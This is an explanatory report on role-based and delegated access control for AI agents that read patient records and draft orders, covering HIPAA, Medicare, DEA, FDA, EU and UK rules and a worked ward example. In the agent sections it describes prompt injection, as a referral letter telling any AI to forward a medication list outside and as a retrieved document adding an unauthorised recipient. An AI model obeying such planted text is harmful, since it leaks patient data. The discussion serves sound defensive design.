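# Role-based access control for AI systems that retrieve information and take actions, with clinical use as the main case

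## Roles, permissions and AI agents

Role-based access control (RBAC) is a way to decide what each person may do in a computer system. An administrator attaches permissions to roles, such as ward nurse or pharmacist, and then gives each staff member the roles that match their job. Researchers formalised the method in the 1990s for people using databases and business software. Organisations now have to apply it to AI systems that read records and act on them, for example by drafting an order or sending a message.

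Hospitals are a useful main case because the law often states who may act and who must sign. In an invented example, nurses and doctors on a hospital ward ask an AI medication assistant about a patient's medicines. The assistant looks up information in the patient's record, drafts orders and sends messages to the pharmacy. The hospital has to decide what the assistant may read, what it may do, and on whose authority.

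### The standard role model

*Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) traces roles to UNIX user groups and bundles of privileges in databases, both of which predate the formal model. That model came from two researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992). Their paper, *Role-Based Access Controls*, responded to the limits of two existing approaches. The best-known American security criteria of the time came from the military and focused on preventing the wrong person from reading a classified document. The usual civilian alternative let users pass on access to whatever files they controlled. Neither approach suits a hospital, where nurses do not own the charts they use and a doctor who may prescribe cannot hand that right to a nurse. Ferraiolo and Kuhn described the concern of such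 organisations as "who can perform what acts on what information".

Commercial vendors began developing products on this model in 1994, according to NIST, and it became an American national standard in 2004. The standard, ANSI's *Role Based Access Control*, has five basic elements: users, roles, operations, objects and permissions. An operation is something a program does, such as read or update. An object is something the system protects, such as a medication order. A permission combines the two, so "sign medication order" is one permission and "read medication order" is another. One list records which users hold which roles, and another records which permissions belong to which roles, so users receive permissions only through their roles.

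Roles greatly reduce administrative work. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference Implementation Within a Corporate Intranet*, by Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn, shows that if *U* people do a job that needs *P* permissions, assigning each permission to each person takes *U* × *P* entries, while assigning them through a role takes *U* + *P*. For 40 nurses with 25 permissions each, that is 1,000 entries against 65. When a nurse changes jobs, the administrator replaces one role with another.

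Users work in sessions. A session belongs to one user, who activates some or all of the roles he or she holds, and the permissions available in it are the union of the permissions attached to the active roles:

available(*s*) = ⋃ permissions(*r*), for every role *r* active in session *s*

Under Ferraiolo and Kuhn's rules, a user can carry out a transaction *only if* the user has an active role and is authorized to hold it, and the role includes the transaction. Other rules can still block a transaction that meets these conditions. In their example, a trainee supervisor has the supervisor role but can't use part of it. An AI assistant working under a nurse's role could be limited in the same way, with the role defining the most it can do and other rules restricting it further.

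Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of the roles below it. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's hospital example, a Doctor can do whatever an Intern can, and an Intern can do whatever a Healer can. Administrators therefore don't have to list shared permissions separately for each role, but a senior role carries every junior permission even when the task doesn't need it.

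Separation of duty prevents any single person or agent from completing all the steps of a sensitive operation. Its static form restricts which roles a user may hold together. ANSI writes this restriction as a pair (*rs*, *n*), meaning that no user may hold *n* or more of the roles in the set *rs*. If *rs* contains four purchasing roles and *n* = 3, a user may hold at most two of them. The dynamic form restricts which roles a user may activate together. For example, a bank teller who also has an account at the bank may hold both the teller and customer roles but not activate them at the same time.

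In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a finer rule, under which the same employee could initiate some payments and authorise others, but could never authorise a payment that he or she had initiated. To enforce this, the software must check who initiated the payment, which a list of roles does not show. Medication orders seem to need the same rule, because an assistant that approved an order it had drafted would defeat the purpose of approval, whatever roles it held.

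For simplicity, the ANSI standard defines a user as a human being, but it notes that the concept could extend to "machines, networks, or intelligent autonomous agents".

### Permissions to act as well as to read

Health care adopted the same structure. HL7, an organisation that sets standards for exchanging health data, publishes a catalogue of healthcare permissions, first released as a standard in 2008. HL7's *Product Brief* for the catalogue describes each permission as a pair of an operation and an object. A simplified extract for a ward might look like this:

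| Role | Operation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Read | Medication history |
| Doctor | Create | Medication order |
| Doctor | Sign | Medication order |
| Pharmacist | Dispense | Prescription medicine |

Only the top row of the table concerns reading. Role-based access control has covered actions from the start. In 1992, Ferraiolo and Kuhn described a model in which doctors could prescribe, and pharmacists could dispense but not prescribe. The table also separates permission to create an order from permission to sign it, so a hospital can let an assistant draft orders without letting it sign them. A draft order has no effect until an authorised person signs it.

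Many AI systems that answer questions from an organisation's documents use only the reading half of this model, checking whether the user may see a document. That can be enough if the system only gives answers to that same user, but the medication assistant also needs rules for the other three rows.

In a hospital, most of these objects are in the electronic health record (EHR). Software reads and writes the EHR through FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), the standard interface for health data. Permissions for FHIR data can also pair an operation with an object. An example in HL7's working draft on FHIR access policies allows doctors to create, read and update certain data for treatment, while dieticians may only read it.

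### Identity, shifts and patients

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation decides whether that person or program may do what the request asks. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) separates the two because they fail differently. An agent may hold a valid credential and still lack authority for a particular action. For example, the EHR can verify that a request came from the medication assistant without establishing whether the assistant may stop a patient's blood thinner.

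Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, in guidance for US federal agencies, define attribute-based access control as authorisation based on facts about the user, the object, the operation and sometimes the surroundings. NIST's *Attribute Based Access Control ABAC* gives the example of a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. The condition "on shift" fits this model better than it fits a role. Ward nurses keep their role when they are off shift, so the role alone leaves the records open. An attribute drawn from the rota changes when the shift ends, without anyone editing the role, but errors in the rota then become errors in access.

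Relationship-based access control grants access based on a link between the user and the object, such as ownership or membership. On a ward, the important link is that the user is treating the patient. Roles express this badly, because the hospital would need a separate role for every patient's care team and would have to create and delete roles with each admission and discharge. A relationship rule checks whether the user belongs to the patient's care team. HL7 added vocabulary for both attributes and relationships to a later release of its permission catalogue. A hospital would normally combine attributes and relationships with roles. For example, nurses may read medication charts, provided they are on shift and the patient is in their care.

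### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving a user no more authority than the job requires. It is meant to limit accidents as well as deliberate misuse. Ferraiolo, Barkley and Kuhn point out that a right granted for a useful purpose can also allow harmful actions as a side effect. If a hospital gives an AI assistant a doctor's whole role so that it can read a medication chart, the assistant may also be able to cancel the prescriptions on it.

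A limit on privileges does little if the software checks it only at login. Security engineers therefore ask for complete mediation, which means checking every access when it happens. Surapani and colleagues apply this to AI by deciding whether to allow each request an agent makes to another system, instead of relying on a broad credential issued when the agent started.

Even constant checking can fail if the system checks the wrong party's authority. A confused deputy is a program that uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose the hospital gives the medication assistant an account that can discontinue any order on the ward. A nurse who has no such right asks the assistant to stop a medicine. The EHR checks the assistant's account, finds the permission and stops the medicine. The check worked as designed, but it let the nurse do something the hospital does not allow nurses to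 do. Preventing this depends on how the hospital delegates authority to the assistant.

### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own produces text. An agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that chooses and carries out steps by calling tools. The developer lists the available tools and describes what each does. To use one, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that makes another system read, write, send or run something. Ordinary software executes the call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose the next step. The medication assistant, for example, might use one tool call to fetch a patient's current medicines through FHIR and a later one to create a draft order.

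In this loop, access control belongs between the model's request and the software that executes it. Surapani and colleagues advise treating the model's output as an input to authorisation, never as the authorisation itself. The number of tools makes this more pressing. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common interface between agents and tools. The study also found that a growing share of these tools take actions.

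Retrieval-augmented generation is a narrower design in which a model answers from documents fetched when a user asks a question. If a doctor asks about the dose of an antibiotic, the system finds the hospital's guideline and the patient's kidney results and adds them to the model's input, and the model uses them to write an answer. An agent can use retrieval as one tool among several.

In both designs, the model takes in text that the user did not write. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction. For example, a referral letter scanned into the record might include a line directing any AI system to forward the medication list to an outside address. An assistant with a tool for sending messages could follow that instruction. Surapani and colleagues classify prompt injection as a form of the confused deputy problem. The letter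 fits this description because its writer has no authority on the ward but can use the nurse's authority through the agent.

### How agents strain ordinary access control

Any badly configured program can have too many rights. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of research from 2024 to 2026, Zhou and Zhang (2026) examine what is different about agents. Programmers fix a conventional program's sequence of calls in its code, whereas an agent works out its sequence while running, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has just read. They derive three difficulties from this difference. They argue from published designs and worked examples and do not measure how often each difficulty causes harm, so their survey is more useful for deciding what to guard against than for estimating risk.

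One difficulty is that agents choose their own path to a goal. When a nurse asks the assistant to sort out a patient's discharge medicines, nobody yet knows which records it will need or which tools it will use. The permission has to leave room for looking around while still limiting what can follow. This complicates least privilege, because the permissions a task needs depend on the plan. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent preparing a report, which could process approved records locally or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Every permission in the outside plan may be indispensable to that plan, yet the task never required them. They suggest looking for a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

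*A*(π) ⊆ *G*

where *A*(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires and *G* the set already granted. If the search finds no such plan, the agent can ask for more authority as a separate step. An administrator who only trims permissions to fit the plan on offer never makes the comparison.

Agents also read text that may contain instructions, and an attempt to widen their authority can arrive in the same form as useful information. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory lists Alice as the permitted recipient of a report, while a retrieved document contains an instruction to copy in Bob. The agent can use the directory entry to carry out an existing permission, but sending the report to Bob would be a new disclosure, which the retrieved document cannot authorise. Restricting the format of the text, even to "yes" or "no", does not remove the problem, because a "yes" can still release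 confidential data if the question is whether a draft has approval to leave the organisation. On the ward, the assistant can learn from a laboratory result that a patient's potassium is low, but its authority to order potassium must come from elsewhere.

Finally, an agent's work can continue after the permission it began with has ended. A nurse might ask the assistant to message the pharmacy once a blood result arrives, then finish the shift two hours before it does. Copies of data can remain after the agent loses access to their source, and a second agent can continue a subtask after the first has changed its plan. Withdrawing permission blocks later steps but does not by itself cancel a request that another system has already accepted.

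Timeouts make this worse. If the assistant submits an order and receives no reply, it cannot tell whether the order went through. Conventional software can repeat the request with the same identifier, so the receiving system recognises the duplicate. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead replan and send a request with different details or through a different tool, which the duplicate check would miss. On a ward, that could result in two orders for a medicine when the nurse wanted one.

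## What clinical law requires before an AI reads a record or places an order

Before a hospital decides what the medication assistant may do, it has to know which permissions are already set by law. In the United States, privacy law governs reading records, Medicare rules govern orders on the ward, and drug enforcement rules govern prescriptions for drugs such as opioids. Most of these rules predate AI agents, and they are fairly clear about who must sign an order but much less clear about what software may do before the signature.

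### Access rights under HIPAA

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) is the main American law on the privacy of patient records. Its Privacy Rule limits the purposes for which a hospital may use or disclose health information. Its Security Rule sets out how the hospital must protect electronic health information. Both rules also bind business associates, the outside companies that handle patient information on a hospital's behalf. A vendor that runs the medication assistant on its own servers would normally be a business associate.

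The Security Rule's technical requirements are in *§ 164.312 Technical safeguards* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. They require a hospital to allow access only to "persons or software programs that have been granted access rights", which covers an AI assistant because it is a software program. The rule defines access to include writing, modifying and communicating data as well as reading it, so the assistant needs a granted right to create a draft order as well as to open a chart.

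The hospital must also give each user a unique name or number and verify the identity of whoever seeks access. The access standard mentions software programs, but the unique identification requirement mentions only users, which the rule defines as persons or entities with authorised access. It is unclear whether an AI assistant counts as an entity. The safer course is to give the assistant its own identifier and record the nurse's or doctor's identifier beside it. If the assistant worked under a nurse's login alone, the log would show the nurse as having opened every record the assistant opened.

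The hospital must also have audit controls that "record and examine activity" in systems holding patient information, so collecting logs that nobody reviews would not be enough. The Security Rule does not list the fields an audit record must contain. HIPAA's six-year retention period applies to written policies and to the documentation the Security Rule requires, but the retention requirement does not mention system logs.

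Two smaller provisions matter for agents. The hospital must have a procedure for obtaining records in an emergency. This is the legal basis for break-glass access, which lets a user exceed their normal permissions immediately in an emergency, with a review afterwards. The hospital must also consider automatic logoff after a period of inactivity, but this provision is "addressable", so it may adopt a reasonable alternative if it documents why. Inactivity logoff works poorly for an agent, because an assistant that checks for a blood result every few minutes is never inactive long enough to be logged off.

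In January 2025, HHS, the US health department, proposed a stricter Security Rule that would remove most of the flexibility in addressable provisions and require multi-factor authentication in nearly all cases. It was still a proposal in July 2026. *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026), a client alert from the law firm McDermott, reports that the government's regulatory agenda lists it as a "long-term action". The earlier target was May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026), which also cautions that such dates are only projections. Clark Hill's *HIPAA Security Rule Update Delayed Until 2027* notes that the existing rule remains fully enforceable until HHS acts. A hospital planning an assistant in late 2026 should build to the existing text and treat the proposal as a guide to what may follow.

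### How much of the record the assistant may read

The Security Rule relies on the Privacy Rule to set how much access is allowed. KFMC's *Technical Safeguards*, an annotated copy of the regulation, quotes the provision that requires a hospital's policies for authorising access to be consistent with the privacy requirements. The most important of these is the minimum necessary standard, which requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses, discloses or requests to what it needs for the purpose.

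The standard exempts disclosures to a health care provider for treatment and requests by a provider for treatment. If a doctor asks another hospital for a patient's medication history, neither hospital has to limit the information shared. The exemption does not cover uses inside a hospital, such as a nurse opening a chart on the ward.

For internal uses, the Privacy Rule requires something close to role-based access control. The hospital must identify the people, or classes of people, in its workforce who need patient information. For each class, it must specify the categories of information they need and any conditions on their access. HHS guidance allows a hospital to give doctors and nurses the whole record when they need it for treatment, if the hospital's policy states and justifies this.

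A doctor's permission to read a record does not automatically extend to the assistant. The rule refers to classes of people and has no provision for software as a member of the workforce. It is most naturally read as treating a retrieval by the assistant as a use by the hospital, subject to the minimum necessary standard. If a doctor asks whether a patient's potassium is low, the assistant needs the laboratory results and perhaps the medication list, but it is hard to see why it would need old psychiatric notes. The case for a limit is stronger when a vendor is involved, because sending a chart to the vendor's servers is a disclosure to a business associate. A business associate is not ordinarily a health care provider, so the treatment exception does not seem to cover the disclosure.

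The Privacy Rule, unlike the Security Rule, changed in 2026. HHS published the amendments on 19 November, and they take effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a Government Accountability Office report to Congress. Hospitals have until 19 July 2027 to comply (Hellman, 2026, *HHS Finalizes HIPAA Privacy Rule Changes*). The amendments expressly permit disclosures to social services and community organisations for coordinating an individual patient's care, but keep those disclosures under the minimum necessary standard. An assistant that arranges home support at discharge would therefore have to send only the information needed for that purpose.

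The 2021 proposal behind these amendments also included an exception to the standard, for care coordination requests by providers and health plans. Hellman reports that HHS adopted many of the proposals with modifications, but does not list this exception among the main changes. A hospital should check the final text before relying on the exception to loosen any limit.

A vendor's business associate agreement that complied with HIPAA before 19 November 2026 can stay as it is until 18 January 2028 at the latest, unless the parties renew or modify it between 19 January and 19 July 2027. Amending an existing contract in those months to add an AI agent could therefore make the new terms apply early.

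### Who must sign an order on the ward

HIPAA governs access to information, but not who may order a medicine. For most American hospitals, state law and Medicare's conditions of participation determine who may do so, the latter being the federal requirements a hospital must meet to receive Medicare payment.

Section 482.24 of the Medicare regulations requires a date, a time and prompt authentication for every order. Either the ordering practitioner or another practitioner who is responsible for the patient's care and authorised under state law and hospital policy must authenticate it. Authentication means the practitioner confirms the order as his or her own, in writing or electronically. A companion section on nursing requires an authorised practitioner to sign drug orders, except for flu and pneumococcal vaccines given under a hospital policy that physicians have approved.

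An assistant can draft an order within these rules because a practitioner still has to sign it. Letting the order take effect before anyone signs it is harder to defend. The rule requires authentication "promptly", not beforehand, so a doctor can give an order by telephone and sign it afterwards. But that signature confirms a decision the doctor has already made, whereas no practitioner has yet made a decision when the assistant originates the order.

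Standing orders come closest to allowing automation. Section 482.24 lets a hospital use written or electronic protocols under which staff can begin a treatment when a patient meets set criteria, such as replacing potassium when a result falls below a threshold. The medical staff and the hospital's nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve the protocol, it must follow recognised evidence-based guidelines, and the hospital must review it regularly. A practitioner must still authenticate each resulting order promptly. The rule does not address whether software, instead of a nurse, may determine that the criteria are met and start the treatment. Federal law does not settle this, so a hospital that wanted to try it would need to check its state's rules on professional practice.

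### Prescribing controlled substances, step by step

The strictest American rules apply to controlled substances, drugs that the government sorts into schedules by their potential for abuse. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) regulates electronic prescriptions for Schedules II to V, which include opioids, stimulants and many sedatives. The DEA does not count an order for a drug given immediately to a hospital inpatient as a prescription. A morphine injection on the ward therefore falls under the hospital's order rules, while oxycodone tablets collected after discharge need a prescription that meets the DEA's requirements.

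In drug law, an "agent" is a person who acts for a prescriber, such as a nurse or secretary. Here, "practitioner's agent" means that person, to avoid confusion with AI agents. The current rules, in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* and related sections, set out the following sequence.

1. **The hospital decides who may sign.** The prescribing software must control signing permission by individual name or by role. It must refuse to put anyone in the prescriber role who has no link to a DEA registration number, although a hospital doctor may use the hospital's number with a personal code. Under eCFR's *§ 1311.130 Requirements for establishing logical access control*, the office that checks the doctors' identities draws up the list of permitted signers, two individuals approve it, and it then goes to a separate part of the hospital. This is separation of duty applied to the permissions themselves.

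2. **The practitioner makes the medical decision.** He or she must determine that the drug serves a legitimate medical purpose. DEA's *Role of Authorized Agents in Communicating Controlled Substance Prescriptions to Pharmacies* (2010) states that the practitioner may not delegate this decision to anyone.

3. **The practitioner or the practitioner's agent enters the details.** CustomsMobile's *§ 1311.135*, a reprint of the federal rule, allows either of them to enter data, provided that only the registered practitioner signs.

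4. **The practitioner reviews the prescription and marks it ready.** The screen must show the date, the patient's name, the drug, its strength and form, the quantity, the directions and any refills, together with the prescriber's details. If anyone changes these details after the practitioner marks the prescription as ready, the software must require another review, under eCFR's *§ 1311.120 Electronic prescription application requirements*.

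5. **The practitioner signs with two factors.** eCFR's *§ 1311.115 Additional requirements for two-factor authentication* permits any two of three: something only the practitioner knows, such as a password; something the practitioner is, such as a fingerprint; and something the practitioner has, a device separate from the computer. The prescription stays on the screen throughout. So does a statement that completing this step is a legal signature and that only the named practitioner may complete it, as FindLaw's *§ 21.1311.140 Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* sets out.

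6. **The software seals and sends the prescription.** It adds the date and time, applies a digital signature, archives the record and transmits the prescription to the pharmacy. It may not transmit an unsigned one. Any later change to the required information cancels the prescription.

An AI assistant cannot carry out the fifth step. The practitioner must keep sole possession of the device and may not share the password with "any other person". Under the required statement on the signing screen, only the named practitioner may complete the authentication, which excludes software even if it does not count as a "person". DEA explains in its *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* that two factors protect practitioners from insiders misusing their credentials as well as from outside attackers. Giving an assistant a doctor's password and device would remove that protection.

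The rules also allow a practitioner to sign several prescriptions with one authentication only if they are all for the same patient and the practitioner has marked each one as ready to sign while its details were on the screen. An AI assistant therefore could not collect a doctor's single signature for forty renewals for forty different patients.

The law is less clear on whether the assistant may carry out the third step. The statute defines an agent as "an authorized person", and the DEA statement draws on the common law of agency, in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under their control. Software fits this description poorly. On one reading, an AI assistant cannot be a practitioner's agent and so may not prepare the prescription. On another, the assistant is part of the prescribing software, like a form that fills in a patient's name, and the practitioner is the one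 entering the data.

The second reading seems more practical, but it doesn't settle how much the assistant may propose. Under the 2010 statement, even a human agent may prepare a prescription only after the practitioner has decided on the treatment and specified the required elements. A secretary may not choose a dose of oxycodone for the doctor to approve, and it would be odd if software had more freedom. In the cautious design, the doctor specifies the drug, strength, quantity and directions, and the assistant enters them in the form. A hospital that wants the assistant to suggest a dose should keep the suggestion separate from the prescription until the doctor has decided. In every version, the practitioner is responsible if the prescription does not meet the legal requirements.

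The logging rules here are far more specific than HIPAA's. The software must keep an audit trail of every creation, alteration, signing, transmission and deletion, and of every change to signing permissions. Each entry needs the date and time, the type of event, its outcome and, where applicable, "the identity of the person taking the action". The software must prevent changes to these entries, and the records must be kept for two years. It must also send each practitioner a monthly log of the prescriptions issued in their name. The eCFR text lists no field for software that drafted a prescription, so a hospital that wants to know which details came from the assistant has to add one.

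These rules have been stable. The DEA issued them as an interim final rule in 2010, and its July 2023 answers still described a final version as forthcoming. The DEA's *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations*, a rule published in December 2026, creates new registrations and record-keeping duties for remote prescribing. Its heading does not list the part containing the signing requirements among the parts of the regulations it amends.

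States can set stricter rules than the DEA, and they also decide who may prescribe non-controlled medicines. Some have begun to experiment with those prescribing rules. Utah, for example, has a programme in which an AI system renews certain prescriptions.

### When the assistant is a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the product itself. Since 2016, federal law has excluded some clinical decision support software from the definition of a medical device. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

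- It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic instruments.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional or gives one recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely mainly on the software.

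In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on this exclusion and, among other changes, relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The revision makes advisory software easier to market but does little for software that takes actions. If the assistant suggests a lower dose and shows the kidney result behind it, the exclusion may apply. If the assistant changes the dose itself, there is no recommendation to review, so the last two conditions fail.

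Software that fails those conditions is not automatically a device. A separate exclusion covers administrative tasks, and sending a signed order to the pharmacy looks more like administration than treatment. The FDA assesses each function of a product separately, so one assistant could combine an unregulated messaging tool with a dosing tool that needs FDA review. The decision support guidance has no separate rules for agents that combine such functions in a sequence they choose. A hospital that lets an assistant carry out treatment decisions should ask the vendor which functions the FDA has reviewed and for what use.

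### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems according to risk. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Software that informs decisions about treatment usually needs that assessment. A medication assistant that suggests doses would probably be high-risk, while a tool that only passes messages to the pharmacy might not be a device. The Act separately lists certain uses as high-risk, including the triage of emergency patients.

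Under the Act, the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must build it to log events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. The deployer, here the hospital, must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. The Act prescribes particular log fields only for remote biometric identification, so a hospital could satisfy the general wording with logs that show what the assistant did but not whose authority it used.

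The provider must design the system for human oversight, so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use, report serious incidents, and inform staff and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system.

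Under the AI Act, a system could act without a person approving each order first, provided a competent person could supervise and stop it. The law on medicines is stricter. EU rules on cross-border care define a prescription as one issued by a member of a regulated health profession who is legally entitled to do so, and each member state decides which professions those are. EU data protection law also requires hospitals to limit personal data to what is necessary for the purpose, with no general exception for treatment.

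The Act's duties for AI in medical devices do not yet apply. Under the 2024 text they start on 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to 2 August 2028 at the latest. For emergency triage and the other listed uses, the original date was 2 August 2026 and the proposed date is 2 December 2027. Whether the triage duties already bind a hospital depends on the outcome of that proposal, so hospitals should check the consolidated text of the Act. Device law and data protection law apply in the meantime.

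### The United Kingdom

The UK has no general AI statute like the EU's. The Human Medicines Regulations 2012 allow only "appropriate practitioners", such as doctors and qualified nurse or pharmacist prescribers, to prescribe prescription-only medicines. An electronic prescription needs the practitioner's advanced electronic signature, which is uniquely linked to the signer and under the signer's control. For medicines given inside a hospital, a practitioner's written directions can replace a formal prescription. The regulations do not provide for software as a prescriber in either case.

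UK data protection law requires organisations to use only the personal data they need (data minimisation). It also restricts significant decisions that rely on health data and are made without meaningful human involvement. In England, NHS organisations that introduce health software must also follow DCB0160, a clinical safety standard that requires a named clinical safety officer and a hazard log. The log records foreseeable dangers and how the organisation controls them, so it does not replace an audit record of what the AI did.

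### From each rule to a permission

| Rule | What it restricts | Who must sign | What the law requires in the log | Left open for AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA Security Rule | Access by people and software without granted rights | No signature rule | Activity in systems that hold patient information; no set fields | Whether an agent is a "user" that needs its own identifier |
| HIPAA minimum necessary standard | Information beyond what the purpose needs, including internal uses | No signature rule | Nothing for each retrieval; written access policies by class of staff | How to define the needs of software that is not part of the workforce |
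| Medicare order rules | Orders without a responsible practitioner | Ordering practitioner, or another responsible for the patient's care | Date, time and authentication of each order | Whether software may start treatment under a standing order |
| DEA electronic prescribing rules | Preparing, signing and sending controlled-substance prescriptions | The named practitioner, with two factors | Each step from creation to transmission, and permission changes; kept for two years | Whether software may prepare a prescription, and how much it may propose |
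| FDA decision support guidance | Marketing of software that goes beyond reviewable advice | No signature rule | No hospital log under the guidance | How to treat an agent that combines advice, administration and action |
| EU AI Act, once its high-risk duties apply | Use of high-risk systems without competent oversight | No signature on each action; national law governs prescriptions | Automatic event logs; deployers keep them for at least six months | Which actions need approval beforehand, and whose authority the log must show |
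| UK medicines and safety rules | Prescribing by anyone other than an appropriate practitioner | The prescriber | Hazards and their controls, under the NHS standard in England | How much of a prescription software may prepare |

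## Deciding whose authority the AI uses

Once the hospital knows which orders need a person's signature, it has to decide whose permissions the EHR should check when the medication assistant makes a request. The assistant could log in as the clinician using it, use one account for the whole ward, or have its own identity and be given part of a user's authority for each task.

Surapani and colleagues describe five layers of "principals", meaning parties whose authority or accountability matters to a tool call:

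| Layer | Principal | On the ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The physician, nurse, pharmacist or clerk who makes a request |
| 1 | Operator | The hospital, which configures the assistant and sets its policies |
| 2 | Main agent | The medication assistant, which plans the work |
| 3 | Sub-agent | A helper that the assistant starts, for example to search laboratory results |
| 4 | Tool endpoint | The EHR and the pharmacy messaging system |

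Authority starts with the user and passes down, within limits that the operator sets. A physician might ask for something that hospital policy forbids, and the hospital might connect a tool that a clerk has no right to use. The EHR is at the bottom of this order and carries out requests. It also supplies text that the assistant reads, such as referral letters, but that text has no authority of its own.

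### Three ways to connect the assistant

Letting the AI use **the clinician's login** is often the quickest method to set up. The AI's requests look exactly like the physician's, so the EHR applies the physician's full permissions, including the right to sign orders. NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their personal and workplace credentials. Much the same happens when an agent runs on a clinician's computer under the account already open.

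If the assistant uses a physician's login and opens the wrong chart, the physician's name appears in the log. An investigator may have only indirect clues that the assistant was responsible, such as forty charts opened in a minute. Sharing the login also undermines the unique user identification that HIPAA requires, and the hospital cannot cut off the assistant without changing the physician's login.

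**A shared service account.** A service account belongs to a program instead of a person. The EHR can identify the assistant as the source of a request, but not the person who asked for it. Because the account serves everyone, it needs every permission that any of its users might require, which makes the assistant a confused deputy. The assistant's own software could check the user first, but the EHR cannot confirm that it did.

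When a draft order turns out to be wrong, staff have to match the order's timestamp against the assistant's conversation records, if the hospital kept them. Many service accounts rely on a static API key, a fixed secret that software sends with each request. NIST warns that anyone who obtains such a key can use it, and that organisations often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. A thief's requests could look like the assistant's ordinary work in the EHR log.

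**Its own identity and a task grant.** Here the EHR receives the assistant's identity, the user's identity and a reference to the task grant, which is the part of the user's authority lent for one task. NIST recommends giving agents their own identifiers, credentials and permissions, bound to the identity of the user or system operating them. According to ADAPT's *Agentic AI will break security models built for human users*, the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, similarly advises organisations to separate an agent's own permissions from those it uses on a person's behalf.

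The main weakness is that the grant may be too broad. Surapani and colleagues point out that an instruction such as "triage these tickets" states a goal without listing the permitted operations, so something has to translate it into limits. If a language model does this, it may permit more than the task needs. A reviewer can at least detect this error by comparing the user's request, the grant and the action in the log.

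Suppose the assistant drafts a potassium order for Dr Patel, an invented physician. The EHR log might contain:

| Arrangement | Entry in the log | What a reviewer cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician's login | Dr Patel created draft order | Whether Dr Patel or the assistant did it |
| Shared service account | Medication assistant created draft order | Who asked for it |
| Own identity and task grant | Medication assistant created draft order for Dr Patel under grant 5127 | Whether Dr Patel intended this particular order |

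An older EHR may have no field for a second identity, and Surapani and colleagues note that the receiving service's own checks often cover only the credential holder. In that case, the hospital would need a gateway, which is separate software that handles all the assistant's requests, checks both identities and keeps its own log.

### Calculating effective permissions

With its own identity and a task grant, the assistant may do only what three sets of permissions have in common:

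effective permissions = permissions of the user's active role ∩ permissions of the agent's role ∩ task grant

The symbol ∩ means "only what appears in both". If the user has several active roles, the first term is the union of those roles' permissions. The comparison must also include the limits on each permission, such as which patients it covers and for how long. If a physician may read laboratory results for every patient in her care, and the grant covers one of those patients for 30 minutes, the resulting permission covers only that patient's results for those 30 minutes.

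Limiting the assistant to what the user is allowed to do prevents people from gaining rights by asking it to act for them. The assistant also has its own limit, so it doesn't inherit all of a senior user's rights. Without that second limit, an assistant working for a physician could sign orders whenever a grant mistakenly included signing.

A grant alone would be a weak substitute for the agent's role. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, recommend giving an agent only the tools that its current step requires. For example, an agent calculating a total should have a calculator, but should get an email tool only when it reaches the step that sends the result. They add that these limits apply only to the current step, while a role sets a lasting limit on the kinds of action an agent may take.

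### The ward assistant's permissions

In the running example, the hospital has set the following permissions for the four kinds of staff who use the medication assistant. Each "yes" applies only while the person is on shift and only to patients in their care or, for the clerk, patients on their ward.

| Operation | Physician | Nurse | Pharmacist | Clerk | Assistant's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
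| 1. Read medication list | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2. Read laboratory results | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 3. Read discharge date | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Create draft medication order | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 5. Sign medication order | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 6. Stop a medication order | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 7. Send message to pharmacy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
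| 8. Dispense a medicine | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Dr Patel asks the assistant to check whether the patient in bed 12 has low potassium and, if so, to draft a replacement order. The grant covers the medication list, laboratory results and draft orders for that patient for 30 minutes. Using the numbers in the table:

{1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7} ∩ {1, 2, 3, 4, 7} ∩ {1, 2, 4} = {1, 2, 4}

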